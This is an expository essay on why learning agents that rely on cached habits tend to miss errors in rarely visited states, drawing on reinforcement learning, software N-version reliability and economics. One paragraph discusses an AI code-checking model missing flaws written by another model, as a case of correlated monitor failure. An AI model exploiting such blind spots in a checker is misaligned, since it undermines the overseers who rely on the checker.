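Computer scientists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*, after a learner who has to judge apples and never finds out whether the ones it throws away were good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) cites an early result by Helmbold and colleagues. The result starts from a learner that would make at most M₊ mistakes of tasting a bad apple and M₋ mistakes of discarding a good one if it always saw the right answer. A randomised version that sees the right answer only for the apples it tastes makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average over T apples. If M₊ and M₋ are both 1, the limit is 201 mistakes in 10,000 apples,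 or 2%. For 10 apples it is 7.3, which guarantees very little. A learner that sometimes tastes at random can therefore manage with one-sided feedback if it has many apples to practise on, but a rare state gives it few. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose which case to judge next. The woman can do this only if she is willing to travel to the seaside more often.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes a program with almost the same structure as a metacontroller. The program labels words in a text, for example by marking the names. When it is uncertain about a label, it can accept a suggestion from an unreliable rule or consult an expert, which takes more effort. A classifier learns to predict when the rule and the expert will disagree. The program consults the expert only when the classifier predicts disagreement,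 so wrong predictions of agreement go undetected.

Brantley and colleagues therefore made the program sometimes consult the expert at random. Without these random checks, it learned faster on two of the three tasks but ended up substantially less accurate. On the third task, the checks made no difference. Even with the checks, the program did slightly worse at marking names than a version that consulted the expert whenever it was unsure. Brantley and colleagues suspect the classifier became confident too quickly, especially about the most common label, "not a name".

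Labels can also be scarce because the agent performs badly. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach web-browsing agents when to read a page as text and when to look at a screenshot. A task that an agent fails either way doesn't show which method is better, so the weakest agents produced the fewest useful examples. The examples were also unreliable, since repeating the same method on the same tasks changed 12–14% of the outcomes. The shortage here came from failure rather than rare visits, but the changed outcomes suggest that a single observation in a rare state is weak evidence about whether deliberation helps there.

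People sometimes get stuck in this way. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a set of opening draws meant to make one bag look better. People showed no lasting bias when the draws could win them money, but they kept favouring one bag and misjudging the odds when the draws could lose them money. Missing feedback only partly explains such persistence. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people were slow to notice that an option they had been neglecting had improved. They chose the best option 44% of the time, compared with 67% when the change went in the other direction. Letting them see the results of both options reduced the gap from 23 percentage points to 12. Both studies tested which option people choose, so they are only indirect evidence about how people decide whether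 to think.

### Which way does the error go?

One reason to expect the deliberation estimate to be too low in rare states, rather than just inaccurate, is that an agent with a high estimate deliberates and then corrects it. Suppose an agent has 100 unfamiliar states in which deliberating is worth +0.2, and its first guesses are right on average, with half at +0.7 and half at −0.3. In the first 50 states, it deliberates, sees the true benefit and lowers its estimate to +0.2. In the other 50, it doesn't deliberate, so its estimate stays at −0.3. Its average estimate falls from +0.2 to −0.05, even though every observation was accurate.

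A similar drift affects shops, which can't observe demand that exceeds their stock. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) calls the result a "censoring trap" and finds that replaying older data doesn't keep a naive learner out of it.

This asymmetry takes time to develop, because the agent has to visit a state to correct an estimate that is too high. In a state it has visited only once or twice, whether it thinks again still depends on its first guess.

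In the woman's case, the first guess came from the feature that the two markets share. For a neural network, it may be an average over everything in training. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar images and texts. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards a constant, usually close to the best guess possible without using the input. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominated the output.

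Kang and colleagues then gave networks a choice between naming an image and abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten possible answers, the average reward for each answer is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5. As the images became less familiar, a network trained to predict rewards fell back on predicting this average for every answer and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A network trained only to predict the right answer never abstained. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, such as images designed to fool the network, and did not test tasks with several steps.

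By the same reasoning, a network that predicts the benefit of deliberation should fall back on the average benefit in its training when it meets an unfamiliar state. Suppose 95% of that training came from well-cached states, where deliberating is worth −0.08, and 5% from states where it is worth +1.4. The average is then −0.006, so the network deliberates too little in unfamiliar states. If the training were split evenly between the two kinds of state, the average would be +0.66, and the network would deliberate in every unfamiliar state, even where deliberating gains nothing. People can make this mistake too. In a Stroop experiment, they carried effortful control over to trials where it hurt them.

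The average also depends on when the agent deliberated during training. The calculation above assumes that it deliberated equally often in all states. If it instead deliberated on 50% of its visits to the harder states and 1% of its visits to the others, the harder states would supply 72% of its observations, despite making up only 5% of visits, and the average would be about +1.0. An agent that has already learned to deliberate selectively may therefore think too much in unfamiliar states. An agent is more likely to think too little if it has practised mostly in well-cached states and deliberated about equally often in all states.

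Networks with few inputs and no limits on their output often continue the last trend in their training data instead of falling back on an average, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference*. A network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 may continue roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A deliberation estimate from such a network could be far too high or far too low. Rocha and colleagues consider the fallback to an average more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion. The woman's −0.08 for the seaside, for example, looks like the value for an ordinary Friday.

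In the learned value of control model, the agent can deliberate too little for another reason. When control can vary in strength, the agent starts from the level it last used and adjusts it gradually. The state before a rare one is usually common, so if common states need little control, the agent enters the rare state with a low level of control. If it is in a hurry, it may act before that level has risen much.

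### Sampling from a wide distribution

The model's method of choosing partly counters the problem. The woman's best guess of the value of thinking again at the seaside is −0.08, but she is very unsure of it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. She deliberates if the average of two random samples is above zero. This average has a standard deviation of 0.35, so it is above zero about 41% of the time. She would therefore take an average of 2.4 visits, or about seven years, to deliberate at the seaside for the first time. In a state that comes up more often, she would find out much sooner whether thinking again is worthwhile.

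The benefit shrinks as k grows, because averaging more samples brings the result closer to the best guess. She would deliberate on 31% of visits with ten samples and on about 5% with a hundred.

Lieder and colleagues start their simulations with even more uncertainty. Before any learning, they put the value of control for a stimulus between −5 and +5 cents per second with 95% confidence, while a person's time costs $8 an hour, or 0.22 cents per second. With so wide a range, the agent would often try deliberating in a new kind of state. But the range is a modelling assumption that nobody measured in the people whose behaviour the model describes.

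Sampling also works only if the agent represents the rare state as something new. Suppose the woman has no "seaside" feature and treats both places as markets. Her Friday visits have reduced the uncertainty about "market" to a standard deviation of 0.05, so she deliberates on about 1% of her visits to either place. At one visit every three years, she would first deliberate at the seaside after about 250 years, on average.

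Her uncertainty doesn't return with time either. The model's update assumes that the world stays the same, so if her estimate was accurate and she was confident in it twenty years ago, she is still confident in it today. This may be why the model had trouble matching how quickly people dropped the green-circle rule, which they had learned slowly. Lieder and colleagues suggest that the model could discount old experience or learn faster after detecting a change. But the agent has few chances to detect a change in a state it rarely visits.

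### Average reward and controllability

An agent could avoid these difficulties by using the shortcut from Boureau and colleagues, controllability minus average reward, instead of estimating the benefit of deliberation separately for each kind of state. One-sided feedback is less of a problem because the agent can estimate both quantities without deliberating. It can update its estimate of average reward with every minute of experience, and it can estimate controllability by comparing the results of different actions to see how much the choice between them matters. But neither quantity contains information about the particular state.

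Suppose the woman earns an average of 0.1 points per minute over an ordinary year, and she uses that average to estimate what she gives up by thinking for a minute. Her estimate is then 0.1 points wherever she is. On a seaside holiday with nothing else to do, she might really give up only 0.01 points, but the average comes almost entirely from ordinary weeks, so her estimate stays at 0.1 and she thinks too little. In a rare emergency, where each minute is worth far more than usual, the same estimate would make her think too long.

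Controllability can be misleading even in a familiar state. One simple measure of it is the difference between the best outcome and the average one. On the original Friday walk the detour is worth 8 and going straight is worth 0, so controllability is 8 − 4 = 4, and by this measure she should deliberate every week. But this compares careful choice with random choice, and her cached values already lead to much better choices than random. The benefit of deliberating is how much better a careful choice is than the cached one, which depends on whether the cached value is stale.

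Boureau and colleagues call the formula a cartoon and suggest that the brain might refine it with more specific information, such as how uncertain it is about a particular action. The broad averages would then be a starting point. In a rarely visited state the agent has little specific information to add, so its estimate stays close to the averages. With more experience of ordinary weeks, the woman would have more precise averages but would learn nothing about the seaside market.

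## How much does it cost when both fail together?

The agent's loss from a wrong cached value and a low deliberation estimate depends on how often the two coincide. Multiplying their average error rates underestimates how often they coincide if both errors are more common in rarely visited states.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 visits, 1% of them to rare states. That 1% might be spread across a hundred states, each receiving 0.01% of the visits.

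As an illustration, suppose the agent's cached values lead to the wrong choice on 2% of visits to common states, and in those cases the deliberation estimate fails to trigger deliberation 5% of the time. In rare states, suppose the rates are 40% and 60%. Also suppose the agent never deliberates when its cached choice is right. Deliberating then would waste some time but wouldn't change the number of joint failures.

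| | Common states | Rare states | All states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cached choice is wrong | 198 | 40 | 238 |
| Cached choice is wrong and the agent doesn't deliberate | 9.9 | 24 | 33.9 |

Joint failures occur on 0.339% of visits, and 71% of them are in rare states.

Using only the averages would understate how often the two failures coincide. The cached choice is wrong on 2.38% of visits, and the chance of missing an error, averaged over all visits, is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 5.55%. If the failures were independent, they would coincide on 2.38% × 5.55% = 0.132% of visits, which is less than two-fifths of the true figure. The true figure is higher because a sixth of the errors occur in rare states, where the agent misses most of them, so it misses 14.2% of all its errors rather than 5.55%.

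The result depends heavily on how often the agent visits rare states. If rare states made up 0.1% of visits instead of 1%, joint failures would fall to 0.124% of visits, and only 19% of those failures would occur in rare states. With these error rates, rare states account for most joint failures only if they make up more than about 0.4% of visits.

Joint failures could also become much more common. Suppose the woman who buys cheese retires to the seaside, and states that used to make up 1% of her visits now make up 20%. Until she learns more about these states, joint failures occur on 4.88% of her visits, about 14 times as often as before. The rate should fall with time, because she now gets 20 times as much experience of them. At the learning rate used earlier, the time to halve an error in a state that had d = 0.0001 falls from 70,000 steps to 3,500. An agent that has stopped learning would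 stay at 4.88%.

### Why the failures coincide

The same thing happens with other numbers, as long as both error rates fall with visitation frequency. Let w(d) be the chance that the cached choice is wrong in a state with visitation frequency d, and let m(d) be the chance that the agent then fails to deliberate. The rate of joint failure is the average of w × m over all visits:

P(joint failure) = E[w × m] = E[w] × E[m] + Cov(w, m)

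The first term on the right is the product of the averages, which is 0.132% in the example. The covariance measures how much w and m tend to be high on the same visits.

To see why the covariance is positive, pick two visits at random, to states with frequencies d and d′. The covariance is half the average of

[w(d) − w(d′)] × [m(d) − m(d′)]

If both rates fall as frequency rises, the state with fewer visits has the higher w and the higher m. The brackets are then either both positive or both negative, so their product is positive, or zero if the two states have the same w or the same m. This result is Chebyshev's integral inequality.

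With only two kinds of state, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in w times the difference in m, where p is the share of visits to rare states. In the example, this is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.38 × 0.55 = 0.207%. This equals the gap between 0.132% and 0.339%.

A positive covariance is different from a high rate of joint failure. If the agent missed 60% of its errors in every state, the covariance would be zero, but joint failures would rise to 1.43% of visits.

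The covariance can also be negative. An agent that has learned to think hard in unfamiliar states might miss only 1% of its errors there. Both failures would then occur together on 0.103% of visits, slightly below the 0.118% expected if they were independent.

### The same result in software engineering

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. To make a program more reliable, they can have several teams write it separately and take a majority vote of the outputs. If the versions failed independently, the vote would almost never be wrong.

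Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. For two versions by programmers chosen independently,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Otherwise, because some inputs are hard for everyone, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

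The effect can be much larger when the failures are concentrated in a few inputs. In one of their calculations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with these uneven inputs it takes seventeen versions.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods. This is closer to the agent's case, because a cached value and a deliberation estimate do different jobs and can fail for different reasons. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that each method has its own θ, and the covariance between them replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative if one method tends to succeed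 where the other fails. Littlewood and Miller also found that using different methods reduces joint failure, which suggests training an agent's two estimates on different experience.

In a similar example from the 2001 review, one input makes up 99% of a program's use, and every version handles it correctly. Four harder inputs make up the other 1%. The average version fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0034% of uses, but they actually do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

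*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes the closest match, in which one AI model writes code and another checks it for flaws. A flaw gets through if the first model makes it and the second misses it, just as an agent acts on a wrong cached value if its deliberation estimate doesn't prompt it to think. Ghanem proposes measuring how much more often the checker misses the writer's own flaws than flaws planted independently. For the agent in the example, the corresponding ratio is 14.2% to 5.55%, or about 2.6. An experimenter could estimate this ratio for a real agent by corrupting cached values in randomly chosen visits and seeing how often the agent deliberates.

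Experiments on software have found the predicted excess of simultaneous failures. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a missile-defence program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

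Even so, redundancy reduced failures from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. A deliberation estimate can likewise be useful even if it tends to fail in the same states as the cached values. In the example, it catches 86% of the agent's errors.

The software results support the mathematics, but they don't show that an agent's two error rates rise together. The common cause in software is the difficulty of the input, while in an agent it would be a shortage of visits.

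### Is the neglect a sensible economy?

An agent with limited resources arguably ought to neglect rare states, because effort spent on common ones pays off more often. Máckowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, develop this argument formally. Their agents decide in advance how carefully to prepare for normal times and for a rare event, and they have a fixed capacity for processing information to divide between the two. They try to minimise

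pₙ × δₙ × Ωₙ + pᵣ × δᵣ × Ωᵣ

The subscripts n and r stand for normal times and the rare event. For each case, p is its probability, δ is the loss from a mistake, and Ω is the agent's remaining uncertainty about the best action, measured as a variance. Each bit of information the agent devotes to a case divides that case's Ω by four.

If the agent prepares for both cases, it divides its preparation best when probability times expected loss is the same for each. So an event that is a thousand times less likely has an expected loss a thousand times larger when it occurs. If the event is unlikely enough, the agent shouldn't prepare for it at all. Good decisions in normal times are therefore no evidence that the agent will decide well in unusual ones.

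Máckowiak and Wiederholt illustrate this with the Fukushima nuclear accident. The staff needed to vent a reactor after losing power, but their emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. Based on their model, this gap may have existed partly because such an event was improbable and partly because the company had limited liability, so it would not bear the full cost of a disaster. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, limited liability makes agents prepare less than would be best for society.

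In *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, Sundaresan (2022) finds that agents who have to pay for preparation also do best to ignore sufficiently unlikely events. When such an event occurs, they become more uncertain and see many different futures as possible. They may spend more on preparation in total but prepare less well for each possibility, so the uncertainty persists.

The agent in the worked example neglects rare states somewhat too much by the standard of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model. If each error loses 1 point, the agent loses an average of 0.001 points to joint failures on a common visit and 0.24 on a rare one. That is 240 times as much, but common visits are only 99 times as frequent as rare ones. Most of the difference would still be a sensible saving of effort.

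But that standard is for preparation, which takes effort whether or not the rare event happens. The agent spends effort on deliberation only once it reaches the state, when the state's rarity no longer matters.

Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points each time it deliberates, and deliberation always finds the right choice. On an average rare visit, the agent now loses 0.24 points to joint failures and 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008 to deliberation, for a total of 0.248. If it always deliberated in rare states, it would lose only 0.05, a gain of 0.198 points per rare visit. Always deliberating in common states would leave it about 0.048 points worse off per visit.

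Rarity matters again when the agent has to learn this, because training on experience weights each state by its visits. Averaged over all visits, the gain is only 0.00198 points, so the agent gets very little reward for improving. If rewards vary by 5 points from visit to visit, as in the earlier examples, the agent would need about 51 million visits under each policy before the difference in overall average reward was twice its typical error. If it knew which states were rare and compared only those, it would need about 5,100 rare visits under each policy, which would take about 510,000 total visits under each.

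The economic argument therefore explains well why an agent might never learn to deliberate in rare states, but it doesn't show that acting without deliberation is the best choice once the agent reaches one.

Whether relying on cached values is the best choice depends on the stakes. Out of 100 rare visits, the agent deliberates on 16 and relies on its cached values on the other 84, where they lead to the wrong choice 24 times (28.6%). If an error loses L points, deliberating on one of these 84 visits gains an average of 0.286 × L points but deducts 0.05, so it is worthwhile if L is more than 0.175. Below that, the agent is right not to deliberate on all 84, although a more accurate estimate of when to deliberate could still help. In common states, the threshold is about 49 points.

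If an error in a rare state lost the agent 100 points, always deliberating there would gain about 24 points per rare visit, or 0.24 averaged over all visits. This is about 120 times the previous figure, so training would reward deliberating there much more strongly. But the reward would still depend on a small number of visits. An agent that enters a particular state once in 10,000 steps may lose the 100 points before it has learned anything about that state.

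A change in how often the agent visits rare states has a similar effect. If these states made up 20% of visits, always deliberating in them would gain 0.04 points per visit, averaged over all visits, instead of 0.002. A policy of skipping that deliberation, though reasonable in training, could then lose many more points even if the agent itself had not changed.

The agents in the economic model also start with information that a learning agent may lack. *Inattention to Rare Events* initially assumes that they know how likely the rare event is, and the published version, *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events*, calls them "consciously unprepared". By contrast, the woman who walks past the card reader hasn't weighed the odds and decided not to think.

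When Maćkowiak and Wiederholt let agents learn the probability of a rare event from experience, the agents pay less attention to it the longer it doesn't occur. In one example, the true probability and the agents' first estimate are both 1% per period. Under the standard updating rule, a hundred quiet periods reduce the estimate to 0.5%, and it returns to about 1% if the event then occurs. The agents are therefore least prepared just before the event, even though they have reasoned correctly from what they have seen.

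Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that preparing for common states helps little in rare ones unless the best actions in the two are strongly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, even perfect knowledge of the best action in the common state removes only a quarter of the variance in the best action in the rare one.

### When the planner is undertrained too

So far we have assumed that deliberation always finds the right choice. In practice, the agent usually learns its model of the world from experience, so the model may also be least accurate in the states the agent rarely visits.

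Let e be the planner's error rate in rare states, and suppose its errors are unrelated to those in the cached values. On the 84 out of 100 rare visits where the agent currently acts without deliberating, it makes 24 errors. If it deliberated, it would make 84e errors and spend an extra 84 × 0.05 = 4.2 points. With a loss of 1 point per error, the gain per rare visit is

(24 − 84e − 4.2) / 100 = 0.198 − 0.84e

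The gain is 0.114 points at e = 0.1 but only 0.03 at e = 0.2, and it falls to zero near e = 0.24. Higher stakes raise this limit only to 0.286, because deliberation can't help if the planner is wrong more often than the cached values it replaces.

Planning with a learned model seems to be less reliable in unfamiliar situations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied copies of MuZero trained on three simple games. MuZero learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible actions. The more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the training data, the less accurately the model evaluated it. This limited how much MuZero could improve by planning, although planning still did substantially better than following its learned policy directly.

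MuZero partly avoids the problem by searching mostly among actions that its learned policy already favours, where its model is more accurate. But this could be a disadvantage when a neglected action has become the best one. The woman has never gone straight to the market, so a search guided by her habits would rarely include that option.

One remedy is to look less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove that the loss from planning with an estimated model is at most the sum of two amounts. The first comes from ignoring distant rewards and shrinks as the agent plans further ahead. The second comes from errors in the model and grows roughly in proportion to

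1 / [(1 − γ)² × √n]

where γ is the discount factor used in planning and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. With 10 samples instead of 1,000, the second amount is ten times larger. Reducing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 shrinks it by a factor of at least 25. In their tests on small random problems, the best γ was often below the true one, and it rose as the agent had more data.

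A more recent paper, *HaM-World* (2026), reports a similar trade-off in tests of a planner on four tasks. The tests varied only how many steps ahead the planner looked. The best results came from looking 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as long. Like many agents, the planner took a fresh observation and planned again after every action, so it didn't need accurate predictions 20 steps ahead.

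An agent can't necessarily tell how good its planner is by checking the planner's next-step predictions. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. The two that predicted the next step most accurately did worse than random actions when used to plan over the longer distance. Three versions on one task are limited evidence, and the versions also differed in how much past information they used.

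Planning fewer steps ahead creates another problem if the agent uses cached values for everything after those steps. Suppose the woman is at the seaside and thinks one step ahead. She adds the −1 for visiting the cash machine to her stored value of 9 for reaching the market with cash, and gets 8. For going straight, she uses her stored value of 0 for arriving without cash. She has deliberated, but both answers depend on the old assumption that the stall takes only cash. To correct it, she would have to think ahead to the payment and remember the card reader.

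Such errors can persist even with a great deal of search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a strategy that defeated KataGo, a very strong Go program, by forming an unusual ring of stones. It could win even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The weakness was probably in KataGo's learned estimates of which moves to consider and how good the resulting positions were, because the program uses the exact rules of Go to work out what each move does.

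If a planner inherits its errors from the cached values, so that it is wrong exactly when the cached choice is wrong, always deliberating changes no decisions and the agent loses 0.042 points per rare visit in extra time. If the planner is also wrong 40% of the time, but on unrelated visits, deliberating would replace many correct choices with wrong ones, and the loss would be 0.138 points per visit.

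The agent could try to learn where its planner is reliable. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a program to estimate how much error its model would accumulate from each state, and to plan less far ahead where the estimate was higher. This made learning substantially more efficient than a fixed method of planning or no planning. However, the program learned these error estimates by temporal-difference updates, as it would learn a cached value, so an agent that uses this method has a third stored estimate that may be poor in rare states.

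A low deliberation estimate may sometimes be correct for this reason. If an error loses 1 point and the planner is wrong on more than about 24% of visits to a rare state, the agent does better to act on its cached values there, even though they are often wrong. Thinking more often could then help only if the agent first had a better model, so its joint failures in that state are not cases of under-deliberation.

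## Would an agent not think more where it is unsure?

People check a map more in a strange city than on the way home. If agents generally deliberate more when they are unsure, they should deliberate most in rarely visited states, and joint failures should be uncommon there.

Experiments give this objection some support. Rats at a choice point in a maze often pause and look back and forth between the paths, as if weighing them. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews evidence that rats do this less as they learn the maze, and that the rats that hesitate more are better learners. Lever pressing also tends to become habitual only after long experience. But these experiments cover the first visits to states that soon become familiar, and don't show what an animal does when it returns to a state after a long absence.

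Two influential models explain why an agent would behave like this.

### Using the less uncertain estimate

In the model that Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) set out in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a cache and a planner both estimate the value of each action. At each choice, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the cache's estimate, which is a probability distribution over the action's value instead of a single number.
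2. It runs the planner, which has its own uncertain beliefs about what each action leads to and where the rewards are. Searching through these possibilities gives a second distribution.
3. It compares the variances of the two distributions and uses the mean of the one with the smaller variance.
4. It repeats this for every action, then chooses among them at random, with better odds for higher values.

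Variance here measures the agent's uncertainty about the true value. If the agent knows that a lever pays out exactly half the time, it has no uncertainty about the lever's value, even though it can't predict whether the next press will pay out.

Both systems start out equally uncertain, but the planner makes better use of a few observations. When the agent finds food, the planner can immediately use this to evaluate every action that leads there, while the cache updates the values of the preceding states more slowly, working backward from the food. But the planner can't search every possibility, and Daw and colleagues represent this limit as noise that builds up with each step of the search. After long training, this noise makes the planner less certain than the cache about actions several steps away from the reward.

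Suppose the cache's variance after n observations is 1/n, and the planner's is 0.5/n + 0.04, where 0.04 is the search noise. The planner's variance is smaller for the first 12 observations, after which the cache's is smaller.

Daw and colleagues also assume that the task may change, so old observations gradually lose their relevance. If an observation stays useful for about 1,000 steps, a state that the agent visits on 10% of its steps has about 100 useful observations at any time, which is enough for the cache to be in control. A state that the agent visits on less than about 1.25% of its steps never has enough useful observations, so the planner normally stays in control there however long the agent runs.

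In a related case from their simulations, the simulated rat could choose between two actions that led to two different foods. This spread its experience over more states, and the planner remained the more certain system even after long training. Real rats trained this way also continue to respond to changes in a food's value.

The model explains which estimate an agent should trust, but not when it should skip planning, because the planner runs at every choice, even when the agent ends up using the cache.

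### When is the information worth the time?

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) adds the missing comparison. Its agent also stores a mean and a spread for each cached value, but it runs the planner only if the answer seems worth waiting for, which it decides separately for each action by comparing two quantities.

The *value of perfect information* is the amount by which the agent's choice would improve, on average, if it learned an action's exact value. The choice changes if an apparently inferior action turns out to be the best one, or if the apparent best is worse than the runner-up. While the agent thinks, it forgoes reward equal to its average reward per unit of time multiplied by the time deliberation takes. If the value of perfect information exceeds the forgone reward, the agent deliberates about that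 action. Otherwise it uses the cached mean.

Suppose action A has a cached value of 1.0, which the agent knows precisely, and action B has a cached mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of σ. The agent earns 0.1 points per second on average and takes half a second to deliberate, so deliberation costs 0.05. Without deliberating, it would choose A. Learning B's true value x helps only if x is above 1.0, and the gain is then x − 1.0. If the agent's uncertainty follows a normal curve, the average gain is

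VPI = E[max(0, x − 1.0)] = σφ(z) − 0.2 × [1 − Φ(z)], with z = 0.2/σ

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under it beyond z. With a standard deviation of 0.5, B has a 34% chance of being better than A, and the information is worth about 0.115, so the agent deliberates. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is about 2% and the information is worth only about 0.0008, so the agent chooses A without thinking.

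If B's reward has a standard deviation of 1 point from one try to the next, and the agent averages the rewards it has seen, the standard deviation of its estimate after n tries is 1/√n. The table keeps the cached means at 1.0 and 0.8.

| Times the agent has tried B | Standard deviation | Value of perfect information | Deliberate at a cost of 0.05? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.115 | Yes |
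| 10 | 0.32 | 0.051 | Yes, barely |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.017 | No |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | No |

An agent that tries B once every ten steps stops deliberating about it after roughly 100 steps. If it tries B once every 10,000 steps, it keeps deliberating for roughly 100,000.

This is a serious challenge to the argument, because the agent doesn't have to learn from past deliberation whether deliberation is worthwhile. It calculates its deliberation estimate from the means and spreads already in the cache, with a short formula that doesn't involve the planner. That avoids both one-sided feedback and the regress. The second step of the argument is wrong for such an agent, because its deliberation estimate is higher in states it has rarely visited.

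In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, the agent was still deliberating after 40 trials with a lever, and it changed its behaviour as soon as the food became unwanted. In a longer run, the agent had stopped deliberating by about the hundredth trial, and when the food became unwanted after 240 trials, it at first behaved as before. The stale value persisted in a very familiar state, as in the experiments on overtrained rats.

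The value of information depends on the gap between the options as well as on the agent's uncertainty, so an unsure agent may still not reconsider. When two levers were equally good, the simulated agent was still deliberating after 240 trials. The woman on her way to buy cheese has a wide gap between her options, with cached values of 8 for the detour by the cash machine and 0 for going straight. She loses 0.1 points by thinking, so by the same formula, her standard deviation for going straight would have to be almost 5 points before she reconsidered.

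### An old value can look certain

The objection holds only if the agent is uncertain wherever its cached values are likely to be wrong. An agent that measures uncertainty by counting visits will be uncertain about values it never learned well, but not about values it learned well long ago, because a count never goes down.

Suppose the woman shopped at the market in her home town every Friday for two years, then moved away. When she returns for a day ten years later, she still has about a hundred observations of it. If she judges her uncertainty by the number of observations, she is as confident as on the day she left, and the formula gives her no reason to think again.

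Keramati and colleagues avoid this by assuming that true values drift randomly over time, so the agent grows less certain of values it hasn't checked. Suppose the agent in the example has tried B until the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1 (a variance of 0.01), and the variance then grows by 0.0001 per step. After 10,000 steps away, the variance is 1.01 and the standard deviation is about 1.0. The information is now worth about 0.31, six times what the agent gives up by deliberating, so it deliberates again as soon as it returns.

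The agent doesn't need to know the rate of drift very accurately. In this example, it deliberates if its estimate is above about 0.000009 per step, so it could underestimate the true rate by a factor of eleven and still deliberate when it should. The objection therefore largely succeeds for agents whose uncertainty grows in this way. The margin for error shrinks if the gap between the options is wider or if the agent returns sooner. The agent may also have learned the rate mainly from common states, which could be more stable than the rare one.

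Random drift is a poor description of sudden changes, such as a market stall starting to take cards. The woman could allow for such a change by assuming a one in a thousand chance each day that the stall has started to take them. If it had, going straight there would gain her 1 point, so the expected gain from thinking would reach 0.1 after about 105 days. She would reconsider the cash machine three or four times a year, often enough to discover the card reader before she had wasted many trips.

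In both examples, uncertainty grows with elapsed time. If it grows only with each visit, the long gaps between visits to a rare state do not increase it. In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) simulate a rat that looks for food in a maze and stores its evaluations of possible routes. The rat assumes a 99% chance that the food stays in the same place from one trial to the next. If each trial is a visit, an agent with this assumption would allow a 1% chance of change whether it was last there yesterday or ten years ago, and would have to notice the change from what happens in the maze. Maisto and colleagues point out that a cached agent can return to deliberation only if it recognises that the context has changed, and otherwise persists with its old behaviour.

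An agent that can detect a change only from the results of its actions needs several visits to notice it. Keramati and colleagues simulated a task in which the correct response to each of two pictures was suddenly reversed. The agent did not become more uncertain and deliberate again until some trials after the reversal. If an agent needed five visits to notice a change in a state it visits about once every 10,000 steps, it would keep acting on the old value for about 50,000 steps.

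### Reliability judged by recent errors

Some agents may use an even simpler signal. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, use a model that Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed in 2014, in which the agent judges each system by how wrong its recent predictions have been. For the cache, it keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors and updates it after each choice:

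change in Ω = η × (|prediction error| − Ω)

Here η is a learning rate. When Ω is low, the agent treats its cached values as reliable. If the two systems seem equally reliable, a fixed bias favours the cache.

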